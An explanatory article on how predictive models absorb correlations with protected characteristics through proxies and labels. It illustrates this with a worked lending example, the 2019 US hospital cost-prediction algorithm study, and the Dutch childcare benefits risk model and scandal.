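# How AI systems pick up unintended correlations with protected characteristics, and the harm this does

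## How a model comes to use a characteristic it was never given

Banks, insurers, employers, hospitals and government offices use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a treatment or an inspection, and people increasingly ask chatbots similar questions. These systems can treat people differently by sex, race, religion, sexual orientation or age even when nobody asked them to and the data doesn't record these characteristics. This usually happens because a person's address, income, schooling or way of writing correlates with these characteristics, and a model trained to predict something will use those correlations wherever they improve the prediction. Computer scientists, economists and lawyers study the problem under several names, including algorithmic bias and proxy discrimination.

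Protected characteristics are traits that the law bars as a basis for some kinds of differential treatment. The list varies by country and field. For the United States, Stanford's course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* names race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability, and adds that the exact list depends on the statute. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, notes that US law also counts sexual orientation under sex.

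### What training rewards

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) illustrates the ordinary procedure with an actuary who works for a parole board. She gathers records of former prisoners that include their age, schooling and the zip code where they lived before prison. These are the inputs, or features. Each record also has a label, the recorded outcome that the model has to predict, which in this case is whether a court convicted the person again within five years. The label differs a little from what the board wants to know, which is whether the person reoffended, because some reoffenders are never caught and courts convict some innocent people. A learning algorithm then searches for the rule that best predicts the label from the features. The rule often produces a score, which a cut-off turns into a yes or a no.

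Training adjusts a model only to match the label more closely, and nobody checks why a feature is predictive. If race or sex helps predict the label but is missing from the data, the algorithm puts more weight on features that correlate with it. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, consider this almost inevitable whenever the missing trait has predictive power that no permitted input captures more directly. They argue that removing the obvious proxies does little to stop it, because the algorithm then finds less obvious ones.

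A proxy is a piece of information that reveals something about a protected characteristic, as zip code does about race in a segregated city. Tschantz distinguishes two things that people often conflate, a proxy's capacity to reveal the characteristic and a model's use of that capacity. Zip code may be able to reveal race whether or not a given model uses it that way. The capacity alone is common, and *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, makes the strong claim that nearly every input to an algorithm correlates with race in some way.

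### Two zip codes

In an invented example, groups A and B have 1,000 people each and live mostly in separate areas. Members of A repay their loans 90% of the time and members of B 80% of the time, wherever they live.

| | Zip 1 | Zip 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People from A | 800 | 200 |
| People from B | 200 | 800 |
| Members of A who repay | 720 | 180 |
| Members of B who repay | 160 | 640 |
| Repayment rate of the whole zip | 88% | 82% |

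Residents of zip 1 repay at 88% and residents of zip 2 at 82%, only because more members of A live in zip 1. Living there does not itself affect anyone's ability to repay. A model with zip code as its only input will accurately learn this six-point difference.

Suppose the lender earns $150 on each loan that is repaid and loses $850 on each one that isn't. It breaks even at a repayment rate of 85%, so it approves everyone whose predicted rate is above that. Lending to all 2,000 people would earn it nothing, while lending only to zip 1 would earn $30,000. If it knew everyone's group and lent only to A, it would earn $50,000. Zip code has no effect of its own on repayment, but using it earns the lender three-fifths of what it could earn with the forbidden group information, and training pushes the model toward that profit.

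The lender approves 80% of A and 20% of B, so a 10-point difference in repayment has become a 60-point difference in approval. Of the 800 members of B it rejects, 640 would have repaid. The proxy also harms people outside the group it stands for. The lender rejects 200 members of A because most of their neighbours belong to B, even though A as a group repays at 90%, which is above the bar.

The cut-off widens the gap between the groups. A score can accurately reproduce the average difference between two groups, but a yes-or-no decision depends only on whether each person's score falls above or below the cut-off. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, show the same effect in logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. Their example model does have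 the group as an input, and it subtracts a fixed amount from the sum for one group. A deduction that lowers a probability of 95% to 90% also lowers one of 68% to 50%. A penalty that is small on average therefore changes the decision in many cases near a cut-off of 50%.

Economists have a formula for what happened to zip code. They call it omitted-variable bias, and *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the standard version. Let the true relation be

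Y = β₀ + β₁X + β₂Z + ε,

where Y is repayment, X is 1 for people in zip 1 and 0 for people in zip 2, Z is 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B, and ε is everything else. Someone who leaves out Z and fits Y to X alone gets a coefficient on X of

β₁ + β₂ × δ,

where δ is the difference in Z that goes with a difference in X. In words: the effect credited to zip equals the true effect of zip, plus the effect of the group times the difference in the group's share between the two zips. The true zip effect is 0, the group effect is 0.10, and the share of A differs by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. So the model credits zip 1 with 0 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06, the six points in the table.

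In the formula, the problem goes away if the groups repay equally (β₂ = 0) or live evenly mixed (δ = 0), because the coefficient on zip code then reflects only zip code's own relationship to repayment. Auditors have used the shift in the coefficient to test for proxies. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) applies this test to car insurers.

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method to remove proxy effects without discarding contentious inputs such as zip codes and credit scores. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* explains that methods of this kind estimate the model with the protected characteristic included, then give everyone the population average for that characteristic when making predictions. In the example, the first step finds that zip code has no effect and that membership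 of A adds 0.10. The second step treats each applicant as half A and half B, so it predicts 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.85, or 85%, for all of them, regardless of zip code. If zip code had some real effect of its own, that part would have stayed. The lender loses its $30,000, and it needs to know the group of everyone in its training data, which many firms avoid recording.

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* also objects on principle to the method's assumption that race exists separately from its proxies. American officials have often used the proxies to assign people a race in the first place. In the late nineteenth century, for example, census takers classified people of mixed Native American and white descent by the community they lived in. This raises a serious question about what "race-neutral" could mean, but the method's arithmetic still works for any recorded grouping.

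### Why deleting the column is not enough

Many developers simply leave the protected characteristic out of the inputs and hope this removes its influence, an approach known as fairness through unawareness. The lender in the two-zip-code example took this approach.

In that example, one strong proxy was enough, and a developer might hope to find and delete it. This is harder with real data, because weak signals add up. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which were slightly correlated with being female in the United States when the paper was written. A whole browsing history reveals a good deal about a visitor's sex, even though one visit is very weak evidence. A complex proxy is a set of inputs that together reveal group membership, although none does so alone.

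Many facts that are each weakly correlated with group membership can together predict it with high accuracy. Suppose the lender deletes zip code but keeps 101 small facts about each applicant, each true of 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and otherwise unrelated to one another. A model that used one of these facts would approve 60% of A and 40% of B. The best model using all 101 would approve anyone for whom more than half are true, which is about 98% of A and 2% of B. Deleting zip code would then make little difference, even though nobody reviewing the list would have picked out any of the 101 facts as a proxy.

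Some inputs reveal a person's group even though few people would expect them to. *Classification* gives the hypothetical example of a start-up that predicts income from DNA. Its model would do better than guessing, because DNA reveals ancestry, and ancestry correlates with income in countries such as the United States. The chapter also cites work that predicted patients' sex from photographs of the retina with very high accuracy.

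Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, trained a model to guess the missing characteristic from the remaining inputs in each of seven datasets that fairness researchers commonly use. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For sex, the score was 0.93 in a dataset of US census records and 0.998 in chest X-rays. For race, it was only 0.69 in COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records. How well a model can recover a deleted characteristic therefore varies a great deal between datasets and has to be measured for each one.

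The same researchers then showed how strong proxies affect a model trained on unfair labels. They flipped a share of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels in the training data to unfavourable, then tested the resulting models on unaltered data. They measured the gap between the groups in how often the model recognised a true positive case. With a fifth of the labels flipped, the gap between men and women in the census data rose from 8 points to 21, and the gap in the X-rays rose from 1 point to 9. With all of them flipped, the gaps reached 55 and 48 points. In COMPAS, even flipping all of them produced no significant change. A model can learn the false pattern for the disadvantaged group in particular when the inputs reveal who belongs to it. Otherwise, the flipped labels make predictions worse for everyone, which narrows the gap without making the model any better.

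Höltgen and Oliver defend unawareness up to a point. They trained pairs of models, with and without the protected characteristic, on two sets of US census data and one set of Swiss records on unemployed people. Leaving the characteristic out never reduced accuracy by as much as 1%, and it narrowed the gap in favourable decisions by roughly 15% to 80%. In one example, a model predicted from education and sex whether a New Yorker earns at least $50,000. It predicted this income for men with an associate's degree or higher, but for women only if they had a master's degree or higher. When sex was left out, the education threshold was the same for both, and accuracy fell from 70.0% to 69.9%.

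The two positions are compatible. A lender that knew the groups in the two-zip example would accept all of A and none of B. Deleting the group column narrows this 100-point gap but still leaves one of 60 points. How much deletion helps depends on how good the remaining proxies are, and with the 101 small facts it would narrow the gap by about four points. Deletion can also cause harm. *Classification* gives the example of medicines whose proper use depends on race because race correlates with some underlying cause.

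### Treatment, impact and how to measure them

US law recognizes two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) adapt both ideas to algorithms. In their terms, a model has a treatment disparity if it formally treats members of the groups differently, and an impact disparity if outcomes differ between groups, intended or not. The lender in the two-zip example has no treatment disparity but an enormous impact disparity. Whether that impact is unlawful would depend on the lender's justification and on whether it had a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model or rule that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap.

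Intent can change how the same rule is judged. In the mid-twentieth century, many American banks and insurers could no longer openly refuse Black customers, so they refused to serve Black neighbourhoods instead, a practice known as redlining. Prince and Schwarcz class it as disparate treatment because the firms chose neighbourhood as a proxy in order to exclude Black customers.

The most common measure of impact is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by that of the most favoured group. For the two-zip lender it is 20% divided by 80%, or 0.25. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Höltgen and Oliver call this "80 percent rule" a "crude test". The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), and its official standing is in doubt, though the ratio would remain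 useful even if the rule were rescinded. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the employment discrimination statute. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC projected in its agenda a final rescission for November 2026, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

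Unlike the approval rate, the false positive rate takes into account whether decisions were right. It is the share of people without the predicted trait whom the model flags. If the lender's model flags likely defaulters, the people without the trait are those who would have repaid. Group A has 900 of them, and the model flags 180, or 20%. Group B has 800, and the model flags 640, or 80%. A creditworthy member of B is therefore four times as likely to be refused as one of A.

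Investigators who cannot see inside a system often use a paired test, in which they give it two inputs that differ only in a signal of group membership and compare the outputs. The result depends on which signal they choose. Two applications to the zip-code lender that differ only in a line saying "group A" or "group B" would always get the same answer, because the model has no such input, but changing the zip code would flip the answer. A system can therefore pass one paired test perfectly and still have an adverse impact ratio of 0.25.

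### Where the correlation gets in

In the example, the groups actually repaid at different rates. The correlation entered through an input, the zip code, but it can also enter elsewhere.

The label a model is trained to predict may carry information about a protected characteristic. Ceccon and colleagues point to crime data, which reflect where the police patrol and whom they arrest, and to medical records, which miss illness in people with poor access to doctors. A model can predict such labels accurately and still be wrong about crime or illness. Similarly, a model trained on the decisions of loan officers or recruiters will learn their preferences along with their judgement, but it may not reproduce all of their bias. In research on microloans by Hu and colleagues, which Huang and Hooker summarise, algorithms with no fairness correction partly reduced the bias of the human evaluators whose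 decisions they learned from, and cleaning the training data reduced it further.

Systems that learn while in use can pick up correlations from their users' behaviour, such as who clicks on what, or from the prices advertisers pay to reach different people. Language models pick them up from the text they train on. They learn by predicting the next word, so if that text tends to link an occupation with one sex, or a religion with violence, reproducing the link counts as a correct prediction.

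The evidence for blaming a shortage of examples from the disadvantaged group is weaker than popular accounts often suggest. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the group from the training data, the gap widened significantly in only two of their eight comparisons. With a fifth of the group's favourable labels flipped, leaving the group out was often no worse than including it, and sometimes better. These experiments used standard research datasets, and a group whose illness looks different on a scan may well need its own examples, but collecting more data with the same bad labels does little to help.

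### Unintended and accurate

Only some of this is error that better engineering would remove. The errors are spurious correlations, which hold in the training data but not among the people on whom the model is later used. A spurious correlation may arise by chance, as when everyone with a middle name in a file of forty loans happened to repay. It may also be local. Tschantz imagines a link between a proxy and a protected characteristic that is strong in Atlanta but absent in Georgia as a whole. A lender that trained its model in the city would then apply the city's pattern across a state where it is false. Removing a spurious correlation makes the model more accurate, so the firm and the people it judges both have reason to want it removed.

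In the two-zip example, by contrast, the link between zip code and repayment is real. It would survive any amount of further data, and the lender profits from it. Correlations like this are both predictive and objectionable. Prince and Schwarcz stress that many anti-discrimination laws target these cases and forbid the use of a trait even where using it would be "rational". Their examples are people who find it harder to get work after a troubling genetic test and women who struggle to buy life insurance after reporting domestic abuse. Telling the firm to improve its accuracy will not help such people, because protecting them requires giving up some predictive power.

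In a middle case, better data do help. Suppose members of B repay less often only because they have smaller savings. If a lender measured savings directly, knowing an applicant's group or zip code would not improve its predictions, and a member of B with good savings would get the loan. Prince and Schwarcz accordingly consider the risk of proxy discrimination lowest where the protected trait is predictive only because of its link to something else that the firm could measure. The remaining gap in lending between groups would reflect the difference in savings, and people may object to that too, on other grounds.

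Prince and Schwarcz's main example shows how hard it can be to tell what a proxy stands for. In it, a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Members are more likely than other people to have a family history of these cancers, so membership predicts claims. Membership would stop predicting claims if the model included applicants' genes, but would predict them as well as before if it included their race. They conclude that the model uses membership as a proxy for genes and that membership's correlation with race is coincidental. Black customers still pay more, and lawyers disagree about what should count as proxy discrimination.

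The insurer may not notice this if its model is opaque, meaning that the people who use or check it cannot tell how it gets from input to output. Prince and Schwarcz, drawing on work by Selbst and Barocas, describe several ways an insurer can fail to understand its model. Its staff may lack the training to follow the algorithm. The fitted model may be so intricate that even experts cannot follow it, as is normal for models that combine thousands of inputs. Or the staff may see that membership of the Facebook group raises the price without knowing that genes are the reason.

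That last kind of ignorance can occur even with a simple model. Anyone can read the rule "Approve zip 1, refuse zip 2", which mentions neither A nor B. But to find the 60-point gap, someone has to know each applicant's group, and a lender that keeps that information out of its files to be fair cannot look it up. Prince and Schwarcz propose that the law allow, or even require, firms to collect it.

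## The US hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues in *Science* in October 2019, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients to whom a commercial algorithm gave the same score. The algorithm did not use race, but the researchers could find the gap because the hospital they studied recorded its patients' race, as American hospitals commonly do. The gap came from the label, because the manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict what a patient would cost, and hospitals used it to judge how much help a patient needed.

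### What the algorithm did

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which offer patients with complex needs dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to choose which patients to offer them to. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The paper does not name the manufacturer of the tool it examines, but describes the tool as one of the largest and most typical of its kind.

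The algorithm used data from one year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent information to their primary care doctors and asked them to consider enrolment.

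Using the score this way rests on the assumptions that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme and that future cost is a good measure of need. The researchers tested the second assumption.

### Same score, different health

The team worked with a large academic hospital and studied its primary care patients from 2013 to 2015 whose insurance contracts made the hospital bear some of the financial risk of their care. The sample contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. Outside auditors usually see only an algorithm's outputs, but this team had the inputs, the scores, the label and the patients' later medical records.

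The study's main measure of illness was the number of chronic conditions active in the year the score was meant to predict. Among patients at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 such conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 among white patients.

A count of diagnoses could mislead, so the team also looked at blood pressure readings and laboratory tests, which agreed with the count. Black patients had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Other studies link differences of this size to differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30% respectively, but the team did not compare deaths in its own sample.

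To see how the gap affected selection, the researchers simulated replacing white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a real algorithm has to predict, so 46.5% is not a forecast of what a better algorithm would achieve. When the researchers trained their own model to predict illness, the Black share of the top group was 26.7%.

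### From illness to cost

Illness shows up in insurance claims only if the patient gets care for it. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower costs for surgery and specialist care, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

Across the whole sample, Black patients had an average of 1.90 active conditions and white patients 1.20, a difference of 58%. But Black patients' care cost only 12% more, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540. Because the algorithm was trained on spending, its scores reflected the smaller difference. It placed the average Black patient at the 52nd percentile and the average white patient at the 50th.

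Two patients might have equally severe diabetes and high blood pressure. One sees a specialist regularly and costs $9,000 a year. The other cannot get time off work, misses appointments and costs $7,200. If the algorithm predicts both bills correctly, it ranks the first patient as needier. It can make this error without inferring anyone's race, and it would also underestimate the needs of a white patient who gets too little care. The error affects Black patients more because they more often get less care for the same illness.

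### Why validation missed it

The researchers' test for bias was a form of calibration. A score R is calibrated across the two groups for an outcome Y if

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white],

which means that Black and white patients with the same score have the same outcome on average. The result depends on what Y is. When Y is cost, the algorithm nearly passes. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked the algorithm against the outcome it was built to predict would have found differences of 3% or 4%. When Y is the number of chronic conditions, the same scores fail by 26% at the cut-off.

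The industry judged these algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, had used that measure to evaluate ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one.

Comparing models trained on different labels would not have revealed the problem either, unless someone also looked at race. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models of their own on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their label, and none had race as an input. One predicted total cost, another the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

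| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on the label it was trained to predict, but the others are never more than 4.4 percentage points behind. The Black share of the selected group nearly doubles from the first row to the last, even though all three models would look like reasonable ways to find patients in need. The researchers conclude that choosing the label is perhaps the most important decision in building such an algorithm.

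### The repair

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on its own national data on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores.

The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. They kept the manufacturer's data, inputs and training method, and still left out race. In testing, the excess fell from 48,772 conditions to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. When the paper appeared, the researchers were working unpaid with the manufacturer on a version they hoped it would put into use.

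Review by doctors had done much less to reduce the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been picked at random from among those with the same scores. According to the paper, doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the P value for this difference is 0.83, so even that may be chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level would have raised the Black share of those enrolled to 26.9%. However, doctors did not have that prediction, and administrative rules on eligibility also affected who got in.

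### Is cost a fair target?

A hospital or insurer that pays for care has a legitimate interest in what patients will cost, and care management programmes exist partly to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the manufacturer's choice to predict cost was reasonable on those grounds. Total cost is the right thing to predict when setting next year's budget.

Total cost is a weaker choice for deciding whom a nurse should call. The programmes save money mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A patient awaiting an expensive planned operation may score very high even though coordinating their care will not avoid the bill. A hospital that cared only about money would therefore have good reason to predict avoidable cost instead. In the researchers' experiment, switching from total to avoidable cost raised the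 Black share of the top-scoring group from 14.1% to 21.0%, more than halfway to the figure for the model trained on illness.

The count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need. It gives mild and severe conditions the same weight, and it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients' illnesses go undiagnosed more often, as Ceccon and colleagues' point about medical records would suggest, the count also understates their needs, and the true gap is larger than the measured one. None of the three labels identifies the patients who would benefit most from the programme. To identify them, a hospital would have to estimate how much the programme changes each patient's health, which is a much harder problem.

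Another objection is that the algorithm only recorded unequal access to care, which hospitals did not create by buying software. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference in spending. The paper points to obstacles that come with poverty, such as poor transport, inflexible jobs and childcare, and to effects of race itself, including discrimination by doctors and patients' distrust of them. In a randomized trial it cites, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black.

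The study does not divide the spending gap between these causes, but it shows that part of the gap has another source. The gap shrank from $1,801 to $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same illnesses, rather than just the same number of illnesses. So roughly a third of the gap reflects differences in which illnesses Black and white patients have. The rest is lower spending on Black patients than on white patients with the same diagnoses.

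In a 2020 article for *Nature*, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus observe that treatment people cannot reach costs less by definition. They argue that anyone who predicts need without data on access has to work out how access affects costs and how it varies with ethnicity. Hospitals did not cause all of the unequal access, but by treating low spending as low need, they gave less extra help to people who were already getting less care. Changing what the algorithm predicts corrects this, but leaves the unequal access in place.

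### Later readings of the case

Writers on medical AI still disagree about what went wrong. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) groups the case with a sepsis alarm that performed poorly and a cancer system that reportedly gave unsafe advice. The review hypothesizes that all three may share a governance failure, in which organizations completed the required checks but their staff did not understand the tools. It recommends training for clinicians, patients and the people who oversee AI.

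Training might have helped here, but only if it had taught staff to ask whether cost was the right outcome to predict. Staff who knew how to compare an algorithm's accuracy between racial groups could have checked how accurately it predicted cost, and they would have found almost no difference between the groups.

### The federal rule on decision tools

In May 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a rule that covers tools like this one. The rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programmes. Its definition of a "patient care decision support tool" includes paper flowcharts, software that reads scans and language models that advise doctors.

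The HHS Office for Civil Rights' letter to health organizations, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), explains that they may not discriminate through their use of these technologies, a rule in effect since 5 July 2024. Since 1 May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or another listed trait as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. One of the letter's examples is an equation for kidney function that gave different results for "Black" and "non-Black" patients and led to fewer Black patients being referred to specialists.

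The duty to look for risks fits that equation much better than it fits the 2019 algorithm, which would have been covered only because its inputs included age and sex. Without those inputs, the algorithm would have escaped the duty, although its label would have been just as bad. The letter also suggests what amounts to a paired test on race and the other traits, which a tool that doesn't use those traits as inputs would always pass. When the rule came out, the law firm DLA Piper (2024) noted that it did not directly address implicit bias, which in the firm's view accounts for much of the bias of AI in health care. But the letter lists audits of real-world performance among the possible safeguards, and such an audit could have found the gap if it had compared scores with illness.

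The rule is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider regulation that concerned gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) lists those parts, which do not include the section on decision tools, and confirms that the rest of the regulation stands. It is unclear how actively the department will enforce the section. Shortly before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology reported that a reorganization, new priorities and the removal of online guidance had made the department's intentions less clear.

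In July 2026 HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. It will now enforce Title VI only against intentional discrimination, though it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change applies only to Title VI, but Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* describes Section 1557 as one of several later laws that adopted Title VI's disparate-impact approach. HHS has not changed the wording on decision tools, but it may now be less willing to treat an unintended disparity as a violation. Obermeyer and colleagues considered the bias they found inadvertent, so an investigator would have had little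 evidence of intent.

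## Welfare fraud models in the Netherlands

Dutch authorities have used models to rank people on benefits for investigation. The people at risk are those scored too high, unlike with the American hospital algorithm, where patients scored too low missed out on extra help. The national tax authority used a model for childcare and rent benefits from 2013 to 2019, and Rotterdam used one for welfare payments from 2017 to 2021. Amsterdam set out to build a fair model, tested it on live applications for three months in 2023 and then shelved it.

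### The tax authority's risk model

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, from a third for high-income families to 96% for low-income families. The tax authority pays in advance, calculates the final amount later and reclaims any overpayment. About 583,000 households received the benefit when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, investigated the scheme in 2020.

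After Amnesty International published *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), members of parliament asked for details of the authority's "risk classification model". The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the state secretary for finance, explained how it worked. Each month, before payments went out, the model gave every application, and every change to one, a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that it contained errors. More than 90% scored below 0.2. Officials then checked as many of the highest-scoring applications and changes as they had time for.

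Tax staff built the model in 2013 from past applications that officials had checked by hand and judged correct or incorrect. Its indicators included family income, benefit debts, the number of children, whether the parent had a partner, and the distance between home and childcare. An indicator got more weight if it separated the correct applications from the incorrect ones well. Over the years staff added new examples, some from random checks and others from applications the model had selected. Officials labelled an application incorrect if they judged that it contained errors, so the label covered honest mistakes as well as fraud.

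The tax authority gave this model a protected characteristic directly, through an indicator that recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff had included it partly because of a benefit fraud involving Bulgarians at the time, and partly because they had found more errors in applications from people without Dutch nationality. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, but never by enough to get them selected on that ground alone. The indicator lost weight as the model received more examples of correct applications from foreigners. The tax authority removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019.

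According to the 2021 letter, the model then stopped using nationality. Five months later, the state secretary told parliament in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) that the model had also used a proxy for nationality, the age of the applicant's citizen service number. The model's own data protection assessment described this as a way to determine how long someone had been in the country.

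The second letter also reported an analysis of about 79,000 people whom the model had selected between 2014 and 2019 and officials had then checked by hand. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented. The 1,000 highest childcare scores showed a similar pattern, with over-representation of families in cities, single parents, families with several children in childcare and families with an income below €20,000.

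The ministry attributed part of this to low earners receiving the largest benefits, but it could not rule out bias. Counts of who was selected cannot show whether the model was biased, because they leave out how often the checks found real errors in each group. The tax authority had evaluated the model's technical performance and the money it brought in, but the state secretary conceded that the authority had paid too little attention to the results as a whole.

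### From a high score to a debt

A high score from the model delayed payment but did not decide whether anyone was entitled to a benefit. New applicants could wait up to several months, while people who already received the benefit kept it but had to wait for any increase they had requested. The officials who then took over the case did not know the score or the reason for it. They asked for documents and, until the end of 2019, applied the law so strictly that they could stop and reclaim the childcare benefit because a piece of information was missing or a parent had not paid a small part of their own share of the costs.

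According to Amnesty International, a missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for Dutch tax officials to reclaim all the childcare benefits a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt was above €3,000, they added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking it, and the parent could no longer repay in instalments. The tax authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it an incentive to reclaim as much as possible.

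These rules harmed poor families most, even when officials treated everyone alike. Suppose two families each have childcare bills of €15,000 a year, and the benefit covers 96% of this for the poorer family and a third for the richer one. If officials reclaim the whole benefit from both over the same missing document, the poorer family owes €14,400 and the richer one €5,000.

Officials also singled out foreigners without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The cabinet has admitted that people with dual nationality were also more likely to be investigated. The model's nationality indicator cannot explain this, because it counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch. The cause must be other indicators or what officials did.

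Officials also used the model's risk scores outside the monthly checks. In 2022 the Ministerie van Financiën found that a team that assessed reports of abuse and helped start group fraud investigations had been adding the scores to its files. Officials had also used the scores to choose addresses for inspection and in inquiries into terrorist financing. Four months earlier, the ministry had told parliament that the group investigations did not use the model.

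It is still unclear how many of the ruined families the model picked out, and Amnesty does not blame it for all the harm. If the law had let officials reclaim only what they had overpaid, a high score would mostly have meant delay and paperwork. Under the actual law, choosing families at random would also have ruined people, but they would not have been so disproportionately poor, single and foreign.

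### Harm and compensation

The scandal harmed tens of thousands of parents and children. Families fell into debt, lost jobs and homes, became ill or broke up. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The data protection authority had already ruled in 2020 that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the finance minister. By then the tax authority had abandoned the model for other reasons. It stopped using the model in November 2019 to free staff for a backlog of appeals and complaints, and shut it down in July 2020 because it did not meet EU data protection requirements.

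Some families had their children taken into care. In September 2026, EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* described a couple whose daughters, aged 12 and 13, had recently come home from a foster family. The government had promised to review the files of all such removals, but the review was on hold. Without that review, it is hard to know how often the debts contributed to a removal.

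By the end of 2025 the government had assessed every compensation claim, just over 69,000 in all, according to its letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Every parent it recognized as a victim received at least €30,000. The average payment per parent was about €40,400 and the total was more than €1.7 billion, according to its written answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house. These figures imply roughly 42,000 recognized parents.

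That number may be a poor measure of the harm. Seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognized at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). If they are right, nearly half of the recognized parents did not qualify. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this, and help for the real victims took longer as a result. The ministry is not asking parents to repay the compensation.

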